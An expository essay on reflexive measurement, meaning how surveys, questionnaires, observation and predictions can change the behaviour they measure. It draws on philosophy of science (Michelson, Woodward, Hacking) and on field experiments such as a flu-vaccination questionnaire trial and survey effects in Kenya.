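# Reflexive measurement: when measuring something changes it, and what statistics can and cannot correct

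## Measurement, data and the process that produces them

A measurement is reflexive when taking it can change the thing being measured or the way that thing turns into data. This problem arises mostly in the study of people, who can notice a survey, interview or test and react to it. Researchers usually want to know what something is like when nobody is measuring it, but they have only the data produced by measuring it.

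A trial of flu vaccination is a simple example. In *Varying cognitive targets and response rates to enhance the question-behaviour effect*, Conner, Sandberg and colleagues (2017) randomly divided 13,803 patients aged 65 and over, from seven general practices in northern England, into eight groups. One group got only a letter from the practice about the coming vaccinations. Six groups also got a questionnaire about the flu jab, which asked them to rate on a seven-point scale how far they agreed with statements such as "I will attend for the seasonal flu jab in the next few weeks". The remaining group got a questionnaire with only background questions, such as occupation and marital status. The researchers then used the practices' records for the next four months, rather than patients' own reports, to find out who had the jab.

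Of the patients who received no questionnaire, 74.7% had the jab, compared with 77.3% of the 10,378 who received questions about it. The difference of 2.6 percentage points amounts to about 270 people. The evidence for an effect is decent but not overwhelming, with an odds ratio of 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.36, where 1 would mean no effect). Because only about 42% of patients returned their questionnaire, this is evidence about the effect of posting one rather than of filling one in. Among those who returned it, the flu questions made no significant difference compared with the background questions, though the trial was too small to settle that comparison. If the researchers had instead wanted to find out how many older patients would have the jab that winter, posting the questionnaire would have changed the number they were trying to measure.

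### Data and phenomena

In the philosophy of science, *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) distinguishes data from phenomena, and *Data and Phenomena* (Woodward, 1989) develops the distinction at length. Phenomena are relatively stable and general features of the world that a theory might explain or predict. Data are what registers on a recording device in a form that people can perceive and inspect, and scientists use them as evidence for phenomena. Each piece of data reflects the particular device and setting that produced it, but a phenomenon should also be detectable with other devices.

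Michelson (2022), in *Reflexive Measurement*, illustrates this with high school completion in the United States. The phenomenon is how many people finish high school, and the data might be answers to a survey question or school attendance records. Michelson remarks that no social scientist would expect the two to match, and that the official records are often more accurate. Since there is only one completion rate, at least one of the two sources is poor evidence of it if they disagree.

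Some of that disagreement may be about definitions rather than accuracy. For example, a survey and a school office may differ on whether an equivalency certificate earned years later counts as finishing school. Innovations for Poverty Action, an organisation that runs field research in poor countries, deals with such questions by separating the construct (say, school attendance), the indicator that stands in for it (the percentage of school days attended in the past month), the instrument (the teacher's attendance sheet) and the data (85%). In these terms, the survey and the school office are using different indicators, and each may be recording its own accurately.

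Woodward points out that "error" means something different for data and for phenomena. Data contain errors when somebody misreads a dial, transposes two digits or makes the numbers up, while claims about phenomena can be wrong in subtler ways, for instance when an effect is an artefact of the apparatus. If a woman who left school at sixteen ticks "yes, I completed high school" and a clerk enters "yes", the data contain no error, because they record what she ticked. A researcher who then counts her among the people who finished high school makes an error about the phenomenon.

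Woodward's main example comes from particle physics. A group at the American laboratory NAL was looking for weak neutral currents, a kind of particle interaction recognisable by the absence of a muon. To catch more stray muons, the physicists moved two parts of their detector closer together and replaced four feet of iron shielding with thirteen inches of steel. The neutral currents they thought they had been seeing then seemed to disappear, because other particles were getting through the thinner shield and registering as muons. The change of instrument had altered the data but not the neutral currents. In the flu trial, by contrast, the patients themselves had changed, and the practice records captured this correctly.

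Woodward also holds that data can be reliable evidence even for a scientist who does not understand how they came about. Physicists detected particles with Donald Glaser's bubble chamber from the mid-1950s. Glaser at first believed that electrostatic repulsion formed the bubbles, and the correct theory, that heat deposited by the passing particle forms them, arrived only in 1958. The earlier detections are still considered justified. This is hard to reconcile with Michelson, who takes the distinction between data and phenomena from Woodward but argues that social scientists do need a causal account of their instruments. Woodward accepts that a large enough mistake about the causes can ruin the evidence. A plausible reason why ignorance did so little harm in Glaser's case is that the chamber worked the same way each time, and it is far from obvious that a questionnaire does.

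### Two meanings of "data-generating process"

Between the phenomenon and the data lies what researchers call the data-generating process. Michelson notes that they use the phrase in two ways.

In the statistical sense, the data-generating process is a description of the data as draws from a probability distribution. A pollster might treat answers on a numerical scale as independent draws from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and variance. A yes-or-no answer can be described more simply, as the toss of a weighted coin. In the mechanistic sense, the process is the system that produces the data. For example, a letter arrives, a patient starts thinking about flu, makes an appointment, goes or forgets to go, and months later ticks a box on another form. Michelson mentions differential equations and simulations of many interacting agents as ways to model such a system.

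Michelson counts a measurement as reflexive if it can affect the phenomenon or the data-generating process. This definition makes sense only if "data-generating process" means the mechanism that produces the data, rather than a probability distribution. A distribution is a description, and posting a letter cannot act on a description. The letter acts on people, and afterwards a different distribution may fit their answers.

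Different mechanisms can also produce the same distribution. Suppose that a medical practice sends 100 patients a questionnaire in the autumn about whether they intend to have a flu vaccination, and in the spring 77 of them say they had it. Perhaps 75 would have had it anyway and the questionnaire prompted two more. Or perhaps the questionnaire prompted nobody, only 75 had it, and two others said yes because they had earlier promised to go. Under both explanations, the probability of a "yes" is 77%. Collecting thousands more answers of the same sort would make that estimate more precise but would not show which explanation is true. The difference matters to the practice because two more patients are protected against flu in the first case than in the second.

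### A notation for what measuring changes

Michelson's own account of measurement error confuses the state of the world with the centre of the data by using one symbol for both. In an example about presidential approval, the survey answers come from a normal distribution with mean μ, and μ is also the true value. Michelson then splits the error, the answer minus μ, into a random part and a systematic part and subtracts the systematic part. But because the answers already centre on the true value, there is no systematic part, and subtracting anything would make the estimate worse. The example is easily fixed by centring the distribution on μ plus the systematic error, and the slip does not affect Michelson's wider argument.

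Separate symbols avoid this. For any one person, let

- Y(0) be the person's value if nobody measures it,
- Y(1) be the person's value if somebody does,
- R be the recorded answer, and
- e be the difference between the answer and the value at that point, so that R = Y(1) + e.

The numbers in brackets follow a convention from the study of causal effects, where they mark what would happen to the same person without and with some treatment. Here the treatment is the measurement. Adding and subtracting Y(1) gives

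R − Y(0) = [Y(1) − Y(0)] + e

and, averaging over everyone who answers,

average of R − average of Y(0) = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] + average of e.

The gap between the recorded answers and the unmeasured values is thus the sum of a change in the phenomenon, Y(1) − Y(0), and a distortion of the report, e. For the flu jab, Y is 1 if the person has it and 0 if not. Four imaginary patients, who all get a questionnaire in the autumn and say in the spring whether they had the jab, show how the parts can combine:

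| Patient | Y(0) | Y(1) | R | Y(1) − Y(0) | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would go anyway, and says so | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes because of the questionnaire, and says so | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stays at home, but claims to have gone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Goes because of the questionnaire, but forgets having gone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The forgetful patient's answer happens to match the unmeasured value, although the questionnaire changed what the patient did and the patient misreported it. Averages can mislead in the same way, since e averages zero across these four people even though two of their reports are wrong. Getting the unmeasured average right therefore doesn't show that a survey left people's behavior unchanged.

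Nobody can observe both Y(0) and Y(1) for the same person at the same time, but Conner and colleagues could estimate their averages across groups because chance alone decided who received which letter. The 74.7% among patients without a questionnaire is a fair estimate of the average Y(0) for everyone, and the 77.3% is an estimate of the average Y(1), where "measured" means having received questions about the jab. The difference of 2.6 points estimates the change in the phenomenon. Distortion in patients' reports doesn't affect this estimate because the outcome came from the practice records, whereas an ordinary survey has only R.

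Which value a researcher needs depends on the purpose. A practice manager ordering vaccine for the patients who got the questionnaire needs Y(1), so 77.3% is the correct figure. A health ministry planning for a whole country, where hardly anyone got the questionnaire, needs Y(0).

In the equation, e also includes ordinary mistakes, such as a clerk's typing error, so not all of it is a reaction to being measured. The equation also covers only people who answer. In the trial, 92.6% of the patients who returned a questionnaire had the jab, compared with 65.7% of those who did not, so an estimate of uptake based only on the returned forms would have been too high even if every answer was honest and the questions had no effect.

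The error in a recorded answer is the difference between it and the value it should represent. Systematic error is the part that stays the same whenever someone uses the instrument in the same way on the same case, and random error is the part that varies from one use to the next and averages out to zero. An estimator is a rule for turning data into an estimate of an unknown quantity, such as "take the mean of the answers". Its bias is its average estimate over many repetitions minus the true value. If the target is the average of Y(0) and the estimator is the mean of R, the bias is the average change in the phenomenon plus the average distortion of the report.

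A larger sample reduces random error but not bias. With 100 patients and a true rate near 77%, the standard error is about 4 points, enough to hide a shift of 2.6 points. With 10,000 patients, it is about 0.4 points, so a survey meant to find Y(0) would give a precise but wrong estimate. The standard remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it, but Michelson thinks this is inadequate when the measurement is reflexive.

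### Instruments under suspicion

Social scientists were blaming their instruments long before Michelson wrote. In 1964 Philip Converse concluded that large parts of the electorate had no meaningful beliefs even on issues that bitterly divided politicians, and that people chose among the answers on offer almost at random (summarised in Zaller and Feldman 1992). But Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, modelled the vagueness of the questions and response categories, applied the model to the main earlier study, and found that this vagueness accounted for nearly all the inconsistency in people's answers.

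The analysis needed three interviews with each person, because with only two, a different answer could reflect either a change of mind or noise. A third interview helps separate them because real changes of mind accumulate, moving answers further from the first interview over time, while noise is no greater after two intervals than after one. Achen saw that the response scale could also introduce error, since it ends at "strongly agree" and someone who truly holds that view can err only towards the middle. To test how much this mattered, Achen merged the categories into three, which should have made the problem worse, and got nearly identical results.

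Michelson quotes Achen's line that "Measurement error is primarily a fault of the instruments, not of the respondents". Achen also thought that progress in understanding political opinion might depend on "considerably more advanced theoretical knowledge of our measuring instruments", which is close to Michelson's demand for theories of instruments. But in Achen's model, people have stable opinions that vague questions record badly, and the problem appears in the error term, e. The model does not allow for a question that changes the opinion.

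In *Making measuring instruments* (Morgan, 2001), Mary Morgan, a historian and philosopher of economics, broadened the notion of an instrument to include mathematical formulae, accounting rules and the rules for eliciting data. *Measuring Instruments in Economics and the Velocity of Money* (Morgan, 2006) gives the example of the US Federal Reserve, which in the 1980s charted how fast money circulates by dividing national income by the stock of money. The formula was the instrument, since nobody tracked the money itself as it changed hands. Morgan also mentions that Margaret Thatcher's government repeatedly changed the rules for counting the unemployed to reduce the total, which could fall this way even if nobody found a job.

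In the 2001 chapter, Morgan described collecting and processing economic data as a set of "experimental interventions" in the information, but "not in the economic process itself". Michelson extended this idea in 2022 to include interventions in the phenomenon, and gave the problem its name. In a 2023 revision of the essay, also called *Reflexive Measurement*, Michelson explicitly accepts Morgan's restriction for much of economics but rejects it elsewhere, since a measurement may change the data, the phenomenon or both. The flu trial supports Michelson on this point, because its questionnaires raised the number of jabs in the practices' records, which they could not have done if measuring intervened only in the information.

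## What makes a measurement reflexive

Under Michelson's 2022 definition, a measurement is reflexive if measuring can affect the phenomenon or the data-generating process. The 2023 revision contains no definition, because by then Michelson thought a precise one would only attract far-fetched counterexamples. It gives a necessary condition instead, that the effect must come about through people's awareness that someone is studying them.

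The change matters because some clear cases in which measuring people changes them meet the definition but not the condition. The flu questionnaire may be one of them.

### The causal definition

Michelson imagines a sociologist in New York who wants to know whether people around the world think well of the city. The sociologist flies each participant there for an interview. For many of them this is the trip of a lifetime, and it may change their opinion of New York before the interview begins. If they answer honestly, the sociologist gets an accurate record of Y(1), their opinion after the trip, but learns little about Y(0), the opinion they would have had at home.

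Nobody would run a survey like this. Researchers already have rough ideas about how travel affects people, and Michelson sees them as the beginnings of a theory of the instrument.

The definition applies to acts of measurement rather than to questionnaires because the answer can depend on who asks. An immigration agency and a lawyer offering free legal help could ask about residence status in the same words and get very different answers.

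Because the definition uses the word "can", a survey that changes nobody is still reflexive if it could have changed somebody, just as petrol is flammable even if nobody lights it. Whether a measurement has an effect on a given occasion, and how large that effect is, are separate questions that experiments have to settle.

The phrase "data-generating process" is more of a problem, because measuring is part of the process that generates data. Taken literally, the definition makes every measurement reflexive. A more useful reading is that the measurement must be able to move the recorded answer away from the value it is meant to record, and so contribute to e, the distortion of the report. The immigration agency's survey still qualifies, because frightened people would hide their status, but a kitchen scale that shows the correct weight of the flour does not.

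Even on this reading, the definition covers more than measurements of people. A cold thermometer slightly cools a small cup of tea, so taking the tea's temperature is reflexive too.

### The awareness condition

The 2023 account excludes the thermometer, and Michelson uses a traffic example to show why. A researcher records when cars are waiting at a stoplight, but keeps stepping on the cable that powers it, which alters how often the light changes colour. The researcher has therefore made the records a poor guide to normal traffic. But the drivers don't know that anyone is studying them, so Michelson does not consider the study reflexive.

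People can count as aware of a study without understanding it, or even knowing that it exists, as long as they know something about the institution behind it. Google's users might behave differently if they heard that the company had dropped its motto "don't be evil". Michelson also imagines a chairman of the US Federal Reserve who delivers the annual economic forecast on television in ancient Sumerian. Nobody would understand it, but investors might well lose faith in the Federal Reserve.

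The condition can be read in two ways. On a weak reading, the people under study must be aware that they are being studied. On a strong reading, that awareness must be what changes their behaviour or answers. The stoplight example shows why the weak reading is too broad. Suppose the researcher puts on a bright vest, and every driver notices the study but drives exactly as before. The cable disturbs the traffic just as much as it did when nobody had noticed, yet on the weak reading the study would now count as reflexive. Michelson also writes that awareness has to mediate the effect, which fits the strong reading.

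But the strong reading excludes a lot. The visitors to New York know they are in a study, but the trip itself changes their minds, and someone who had won the same trip in a raffle might come home with the same new opinion. The flu questionnaire may simply remind patients to book an appointment, as a poster in a pharmacy might, in which case their thoughts about being in a study play no part.

For a researcher who wants to know Y(0), the error is the same size however it arose, but the remedy depends on the cause. Hiding behind a hedge would remove an effect of being watched, but at the stoplight the researcher needs to stand somewhere else. This is a good reason to keep the causal definition and to treat awareness as one way, probably a very common one among people, that measuring interferes.

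Michelson uses a thought experiment to argue that awareness is not sufficient for reflexivity. In it, alien social scientists study human behaviour without leaving any trace. Some people believe in aliens anyway and change their behaviour to frustrate the alien researchers. These people are in a sense aware of the study, but it has no effect on them. They would behave the same way if no alien had ever looked at Earth, so Y(1) equals Y(0).

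It is hard to see why the aliens should count against having a definition at all. A definition could avoid the problem by requiring that the measuring help to cause the awareness, and that the awareness cause the change. Michelson might object that people often react to the reputation of a neighbouring institution, as when a president's remarks about immigrants make some residents wary of a census. But residents can decide not to return a census form only after they receive one, so the measuring still helps to cause the change.

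The 2023 account also contains a tension. Michelson writes that reflexivity clearly requires some causal effect, but also that an election forecast is reflexive whether or not it has one, provided that voters know about it. Michelson has a reasonable motive for the second claim. If reflexivity depended on actual effects, two nearly identical forecasts issued on different days could differ in whether they were reflexive, and a forecast might change people's reasons for voting without changing a single vote. The word "can" in the 2022 definition resolves the tension, since both forecasts could sway voters even if only one does. But it also makes almost all social science reflexive, except for the study of the past and of people who know nothing of the research. Michelson accepts this and adds that the effects are often quite minor.

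### The Stanford Prison Experiment

The 2023 essay uses a real case instead of the trip to New York. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo recruited participants for a simulated prison planned to last one to two weeks. It ended early, after some prisoners became withdrawn, one broke down in tears, and some guards turned sadistic. Michelson takes these reactions as clear proof that the measurement affected the phenomenon.

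Feest (2022), in *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter*, borrows from the psychologist Lee Cronbach a distinction between a study's treatment, which is what researchers do to participants to see what happens, and its observing operation, which is how they record what happens. Zimbardo wanted to know the psychological effects of becoming a prisoner or a guard, so life in his mock prison was the treatment and the distress was its outcome. The distress alone doesn't show that measuring the participants changed them. Testing for that effect would require comparing two identical mock prisons, one with observers and one without.

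In the flu trial, sending the questionnaire was the treatment, because the researchers wanted to know the effect of asking. Usually, the treatment and the measurement are separate.

Michelson could still be right about the prison if the guards were harsh because they thought Zimbardo wanted them to be. In that case, their awareness of the study changed what they did. Feest treats the wish to please an experimenter as a separate source of error, which can distort the result even when the treatment and the recording both work properly. Showing that this happened in the prison would require evidence about what the guards believed about the study, because their cruelty alone is compatible with either explanation.

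### Rival conceptions of reactivity

Philosophers of the human sciences usually call this reactivity, and they disagree about where it begins. *Reactivity in the human sciences* (Marchionni, Zahle and Godman, 2024) describes two standard conceptions. On the awareness conception, reactivity occurs when participants' awareness of being studied influences their behaviour or attitudes during data collection. On the unintended-effect conception, it occurs when the research influences participants in ways the researcher did not intend.

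Suppose a researcher shows enthusiasm for a task so that participants will do their best, and they notice this and make an effort. This is reactivity on the awareness conception, because the participants are responding to what they think the researcher wants, but not on the unintended-effect conception, because the researcher meant it to happen. When a researcher accidentally influences people who do not know that any research is going on, as at the stoplight, the effect is reactivity only on the unintended-effect conception.

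Feest defines reactivity much more broadly, as a disposition to react. Psychologists could not collect any data without it. Feest's main example is an experiment that Strack and colleagues published in 1988. Some participants held a pen in their teeth, which uses the muscles of a smile, and others held it in their pursed lips. All rated how funny some cartoons were. The researchers needed the participants' faces to react to the pen, and their amusement to react to their faces. To keep participants from realising that they were smiling, the researchers told them that the study was about coping with an impaired hand. Those with the pen in their teeth found the cartoons slightly funnier, although other laboratories later struggled to reproduce the result. On this view, designing an experiment means provoking some reactions and suppressing others.

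If awareness has to do the causing, the conceptions sort three of the cases as follows:

| Case | Causal definition | Awareness | Unintended effect | Disposition to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trip to New York changes participants' opinions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The researcher disturbs the stoplight | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The researcher's enthusiasm makes participants try harder | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

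Feest is right that there are no psychological data without reactions, but researchers can't use a concept that covers every reaction to identify the ones they should worry about. Marchionni and colleagues therefore exclude ordinary compliance, since a participant doing a task because the researcher asked is no reason to doubt the results.

Whether researchers intend to change what they measure is also a poor guide to whether the measurement is reflexive, at least for someone who wants to know Y(0). The researchers in the flu trial hoped that their questionnaires would raise vaccination, but the rise was still a departure from what patients would otherwise have done.

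Some definitions also require that reactivity distort the findings. Marchionni and colleagues disagree, and an example from Julie Zahle's work shows why. A member of a community under study may treat a visiting researcher differently because she is a woman. That is a reaction to her presence, but if she knows its cause, she has learned something about how that person treats women.

### Predictions, classifications and models

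People can react to what researchers conclude as well as to the collection of data, and philosophers have been discussing reactions to conclusions for longer. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described how a false rumour that a bank is insolvent can lead its customers to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. A prediction can also prevent the outcome it describes. In an example that the philosopher Roger Buck discussed in 1963, an economist forecasts an oversupply of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. The growers believe the forecast and use their land for other things, so the oversupply never happens.

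The debate over how to define these reflexive predictions closely resembles the disagreement between Michelson's two accounts. Buck required that people believe the prediction and act on it. In 1973, George Romanos required only that the way somebody words and spreads a prediction helps to make it true or false. In 1986, Emile Grunberg again included belief in the definition, requiring that the people concerned be able to understand the prediction and at least partly believe it.

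Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, also requires belief, and offers a counterexample to Romanos. A scholar predicts how many papers will appear in open journals about the measurement of science, and publishes the prediction in one of those journals. Without this paper the total would have fallen one short, so the paper makes its own prediction true. As with the stoplight, the effect is causal but doesn't depend on anyone believing the prediction, or even reading it.

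Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, made the concept probabilistic. Suppose Smith leads Jones by nine votes among voters who have made up their minds, and ten undecided voters will each decide by tossing a coin. Jones can win only if all ten choose Jones, a chance of 1 in 1,024. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones. Jones now leads by nine, and Smith can win only if all ten choose Smith. The announcement has raised Jones's chance of winning from about 0.1% to about 99.9%, without guaranteeing it. Kopec calls such predictions weakly reflexive. Charles Lowe later stressed that reflexivity comes in degrees. For example, a warning about a bank would probably affect it more in a national newspaper than in a student one.

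Kopec also shows that announcing a prediction can change how strongly the outcome supports the hypothesis behind it. Three voters, A, B and C, will choose between candidates X and Y by tossing coins. An analyst who thinks that A will vote for X predicts that X will win. If the analyst keeps quiet, the probability that X wins is 3/4 if the hypothesis about A is true and 1/4 if it is false, so a win for X favours the hypothesis by 3 to 1. If the analyst announces the prediction and this makes B certain to vote for X, the two probabilities become 1 and 1/2, and a win for X favours the hypothesis by only 2 to 1. With other reactions the ratio can rise to 4 or drop to 3/4, and at 3/4 a win for X is evidence against the hypothesis. Cejka (2022) responded in *Reflexivity of Predictions as a Statistical Bias* by treating the effect as a bias.

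A measurement can change people without predicting or asserting anything. A flu questionnaire makes no claim that anyone could believe or disbelieve, but it can affect the people who answer it before there is any result to publish. In an opinion poll, the interviews may change the thousand or so people who take part, and the published figure may also sway millions who were not interviewed.

Looping effects, which the philosopher Ian Hacking described in 1995, begin with classification. When scientists classify people, those people may take on the features of the category or resist them, and the scientists then have to describe a category that has changed. Marchionni and colleagues recount one of Hacking's cases, in which refugee children in Sweden gradually withdrew from life between 2003 and 2005. Many stopped eating, speaking and moving about. Hacking thought that a few had a rare disorder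 called pervasive refusal syndrome. He thought that others, under pressure from relatives who hoped for asylum, imitated media portrayals of it until they had the condition themselves. Some former patients have since said that their parents pressed them to pretend. On Hacking's account, the idea of the disorder could spread without any doctor examining a child. This distinguishes looping from reflexive measurement, though telling patients their diagnosis might cause both.

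Economists' models can change markets in a similar way, an effect that sociologists call performativity. Donald MacKenzie describes how traders adopted the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options, after which market prices moved closer to those the formula implied. Michel Callon concluded more generally that economics shapes the economy rather than observing how it works. Uskali Mäki and Francesco Guala are less convinced. Mäki replies that the market still exists for a model to describe, even if the model has changed it, and Guala compares such a model to the convention of driving on the left, which people follow because they expect others to. If formulae can be instruments, as Morgan holds, the Black–Scholes case is close to reflexive measurement, since traders used the formula to work out what an option was worth. Goodhart's law, about measures that become targets, is a similar borderline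 case.

### Do only the social sciences have this problem?

Merton thought that self-fulfilling prophecies marked a difference between the social and the natural sciences. Adolf Grünbaum answered in 1956 with the example of a homing missile. A computer predicts that the missile will miss and sends it new instructions, and the missile changes course and hits its target. Grünbaum asked how this differs in principle from the response of the wheat growers. Buck replied that the missile obeys orders, whereas the growers act on a belief, but as Marchionni and colleagues note, he did not explain what the difference amounts to. Romanos thought the difference had no consequences, since belief was only one of many possible mechanisms.

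A thermostat is closer to measurement, because it takes a room's temperature and switches on the heating in response. On the causal definition, this is reflexive if the phenomenon is the temperature over the next hour, but not if it is the temperature at the moment of the reading, which the thermostat may record correctly. Michelson says that whether missiles and thermostats count as reflexive on the awareness account depends on what agency and awareness are, and leaves the question open.

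Harel separates two claims that earlier writers tended to mix: that reactivity occurs only in the social sciences, and that it occurs only where people are involved. The first claim has a counterexample in zoology, where many scientists expected the snow leopard to die out soon. Governments and other organisations acted to save it, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared it no longer endangered. On the second claim, Harel thinks reactivity requires agents who can act on beliefs. In practice these are human, but rational aliens, sophisticated robots or advanced AI systems could in principle qualify.

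In the leopards' case, though, it was people who reacted. Monkeys are a better test for measurement because the observed animal itself responds to the observer. Michelson cites evidence that watching capuchins changes their behaviour, and that the effect can diminish as the animals get used to company. Primatology is a natural science, and a capuchin is surely aware of the person standing under its tree. Reflexive measurement therefore occurs in both kinds of science, even if it requires awareness.

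Physical and social measurement may still differ in degree. A physicist can calculate how much a thermometer cools a cup of tea. Robert Northcott, whose work Marchionni and colleagues review, argues that many causal relations hold only under very specific conditions, which can make it hard to predict whether people will react at all. The reviewers take his argument to imply that such relations are more common in social life. If so, a social scientist will usually know less than a physicist about how an instrument affects what it measures.

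### What measuring can change

Whatever one calls the effect, a researcher who wants to deal with it needs to know what the measuring has changed.

The measurement may have changed what people do, as in the flu trial. In that case better records don't help, because they can only show Y(1) more accurately.

The measurement may instead have changed only what people report. Someone who hides their immigration status from an official has the same status as before, so the whole effect is in the error, e. A more trustworthy source, if one exists, can correct that error.

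Measuring can also create the thing being measured, or change what the question means to the person answering. Someone who has never thought about a trade treaty may form an opinion only when an interviewer asks about it, so there is no earlier opinion for the answer to match. Marchionni and colleagues also discuss Rosa Runhardt's work on surveys that lead people to redefine what they are reporting on. Filling in a questionnaire about depression might change a person's idea of what depression is, so that when they answer the same questions a month later, they are reporting on something slightly different. A change in their score is then hard to interpret, because they may feel just as they did before.

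## When being asked or watched changes behaviour

The flu trial could show a change in what people did because it had a randomly chosen comparison group and did not rely on patients' own reports. A set of experiments on other behaviours had the same advantages.

### Five field experiments

*Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates* (Zwane, Zinman and colleagues, 2011) describes five field experiments in developing countries. In each one, the researchers randomly chose whom to survey about health or household finances, then tracked use of a related product without asking anyone about it. One experiment was about water treatment in Kenya, two were about health insurance in the Philippines, and two were about small loans in Morocco and India.

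In all three health experiments, the surveys made people more likely to use the product. The economist Jed Friedman, writing for the World Bank in *Sometimes a survey interview bequeaths more than the token gift of appreciation*, reports that in one of the Philippine experiments surveyed households were 25% more likely to take up insurance. This increase is relative, so if 12 in 100 households would have bought insurance anyway, 15 would buy it after a survey. The effect appeared even when the offer came several months after the interview. At most six of the survey's several hundred questions were about insurance, and the interviewers did not come back.

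In the two lending experiments, Zwane and colleagues found that being surveyed had no detectable effect on borrowing. They speculate that attention explains the difference. A household short of money may already be thinking about loans, but may not think about hospital bills until a surveyor asks about them. That is plausible, but insurance and loans differ in many other ways, and the two experiments could have missed a small effect.

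### How frequent interviews hid the benefit of cleaner water

The Kenyan experiment was part of a larger trial of spring protection, which means sealing off a spring to keep out dirty surface water. Kremer, Leino and colleagues estimate in *Spring Cleaning* that protection reduced faecal contamination by 66% and child diarrhoea by a quarter. Water in people's homes improved less than water at the springs because it became contaminated again on the way.

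Many studies of clean water measure diarrhoea by visiting mothers often and asking about their children. *Providing Safe Water* (Ahuja, Kremer and Zwane, 2010) summarises an experiment on whether the visits themselves matter. Researchers randomly assigned some households to an interview every two weeks and others to one every six months. Mothers interviewed more often reported less diarrhoea, and tests found chlorine in more of their households' drinking water. These effects were large enough to change the researchers' conclusion about whether protecting springs works.

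Interviews can change the estimated effect of spring protection even when researchers interview households at protected and unprotected springs equally often. Measuring both groups in the same way protects the comparison only if the measuring has the same effect on both. As an invented example, suppose that among households with few interviews, 20 children in 100 have diarrhoea if their spring is unprotected and 15 if it is protected. Suppose also that frequent interviews lead many families to chlorinate their water. Chlorine kills germs from either kind of spring, so the figure might drop to 10 in both groups. Protection then prevents five cases per 100 children when measured by Y(0), and none when measured by Y(1). If frequent interviews had instead removed five cases per 100 from each group, the difference would have stayed the same.

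Protecting a spring does little for families who already chlorinate their water. But almost nobody in rural Kenya is interviewed every two weeks, so a government deciding whether to pay for spring protection needs the answer for Y(0), the outcome without those interviews.

The chlorine tests show that behaviour changed, but not that this explains the whole fall in reported diarrhoea. Ahuja and colleagues also mention respondents' tiredness and mothers' wish to make a good impression, both of which would affect e. They add that in many published studies the reported rate of diarrhoea falls over time even without an intervention, as it would if repeated visits were changing behaviour, reports or both.

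### A survey that sold a farm product

In *The Impact of Being Surveyed on the Adoption of Agricultural Technology*, Treurniet (2021) tested whether the results of Zwane and colleagues would carry over to farming in eastern Kenya. A mould on maize there often produces aflatoxin, a poison that can cause cancer and liver damage. A new product called Aflasafe reduces the contamination if farmers apply it before the maize flowers. Innovations for Poverty Action surveyed some members of local farmers' groups before Aflasafe went on sale at half price. The survey had up to 158 questions. At most nine were about aflatoxin, and none were about whether the farmer planned to buy anything.

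A lottery set the order in which staff called farmers for interviews, but not everyone they called took part. Comparing surveyed with unsurveyed farmers could mislead, because those who take part may also be keener to try new products. Treurniet instead used the lottery to estimate the survey's effect. Roughly speaking, if winning a place raised a farmer's chance of being surveyed by 73 percentage points and the chance of buying by 6.7 points, the effect of the survey would be 6.7 divided by 0.73, or 9.2 points.

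The estimate was 9.2 points for farmers whose participation depended on the lottery. These farmers also bought about a third of a kilogram more on average. Both figures come from sales records that covered surveyed and unsurveyed farmers, so they show a change in what farmers bought.

The first training session on Aflasafe often took place on the same day and in the same place as the survey, so surveyed farmers might have bought more because they were there for the training. Treurniet reasoned that, if so, the effect should be larger for farmers invited two or three days ahead than for last-minute replacements, because those invited earlier would be the most likely to attend both. The effect was not larger for them. This check is sensible but indirect, since it does not compare the attendance of surveyed and unsurveyed farmers.

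The same project tested whether farmers would use more Aflasafe if they could sell safe maize at a slightly higher price. The offer increased the amount bought by farmers who were not surveyed. Among surveyed farmers, the increase was much smaller and not statistically significant. This resembles the result at the Kenyan springs, but the evidence here is weak, because the difference between the two increases was not significant either. Treurniet accepts that it could be due to chance.

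### The question-behaviour effect

Psychologists had been studying something similar for decades, mostly by asking people what they expected to do. In 1980 Steven Sherman asked people to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting for a cancer charity, and nearly half said they would. When the charity later called, 31% of those asked for a prediction agreed to collect, compared with about 4% of people who had made no prediction. Sherman called this the self-erasing nature of errors of prediction, because people greatly overestimated their generosity but became more generous after making the prediction.

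In the market research study *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?* (1993), Vicki Morwitz, Eric Johnson and David Schmittlein found that asking households once whether they intended to buy a car or a computer made them more likely to buy one. Asking repeatedly made households with little intention of buying less likely to buy. They called this the mere-measurement effect. Other researchers called it self-prophecy, and most now call it the question-behaviour effect.

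*A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect* (Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, 2016) combined 104 experiments on behaviours including voting, recycling and cheating at college.

*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) reports a stricter test, because it includes only randomised trials with health behaviour as the outcome. The main analysis combined 43 trials, with about 104,000 participants in total, and compared people who answered or received questions with people who did not. The average difference was 0.06 standard deviations in the healthy direction (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09). In an earlier version of the review, with 33 trials, the difference was 0.09.

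A standard deviation measures how much people differ from each other. If weekly exercise has a standard deviation of 100 minutes, an effect of 0.06 standard deviations means an extra six minutes per person. For behaviours that people either do or don't do, a common conversion turns 0.06 into an odds ratio of about 1.11. This would raise a rate of 10% to about 11%, 50% to just under 53%, and 75% to 77%. A trial needs more than 4,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small.

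The effect of being asked does not distort a single survey about the past, because asking people whether they had a flu jab last winter cannot change whether they had it. A few thousand interviews would not noticeably alter a country's vaccination rate either. The effect becomes a problem when researchers return to the same people, as they do in labour-force surveys and most medical trials, and treat them as typical of everyone else. A shift of two or three percentage points can then be as large as the change the researchers hope to detect.

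The average effect was 0.06 both in trials that recorded behaviour objectively and in trials that relied on self-reports. This is good evidence that the average effect does not come only from people describing themselves more favourably.

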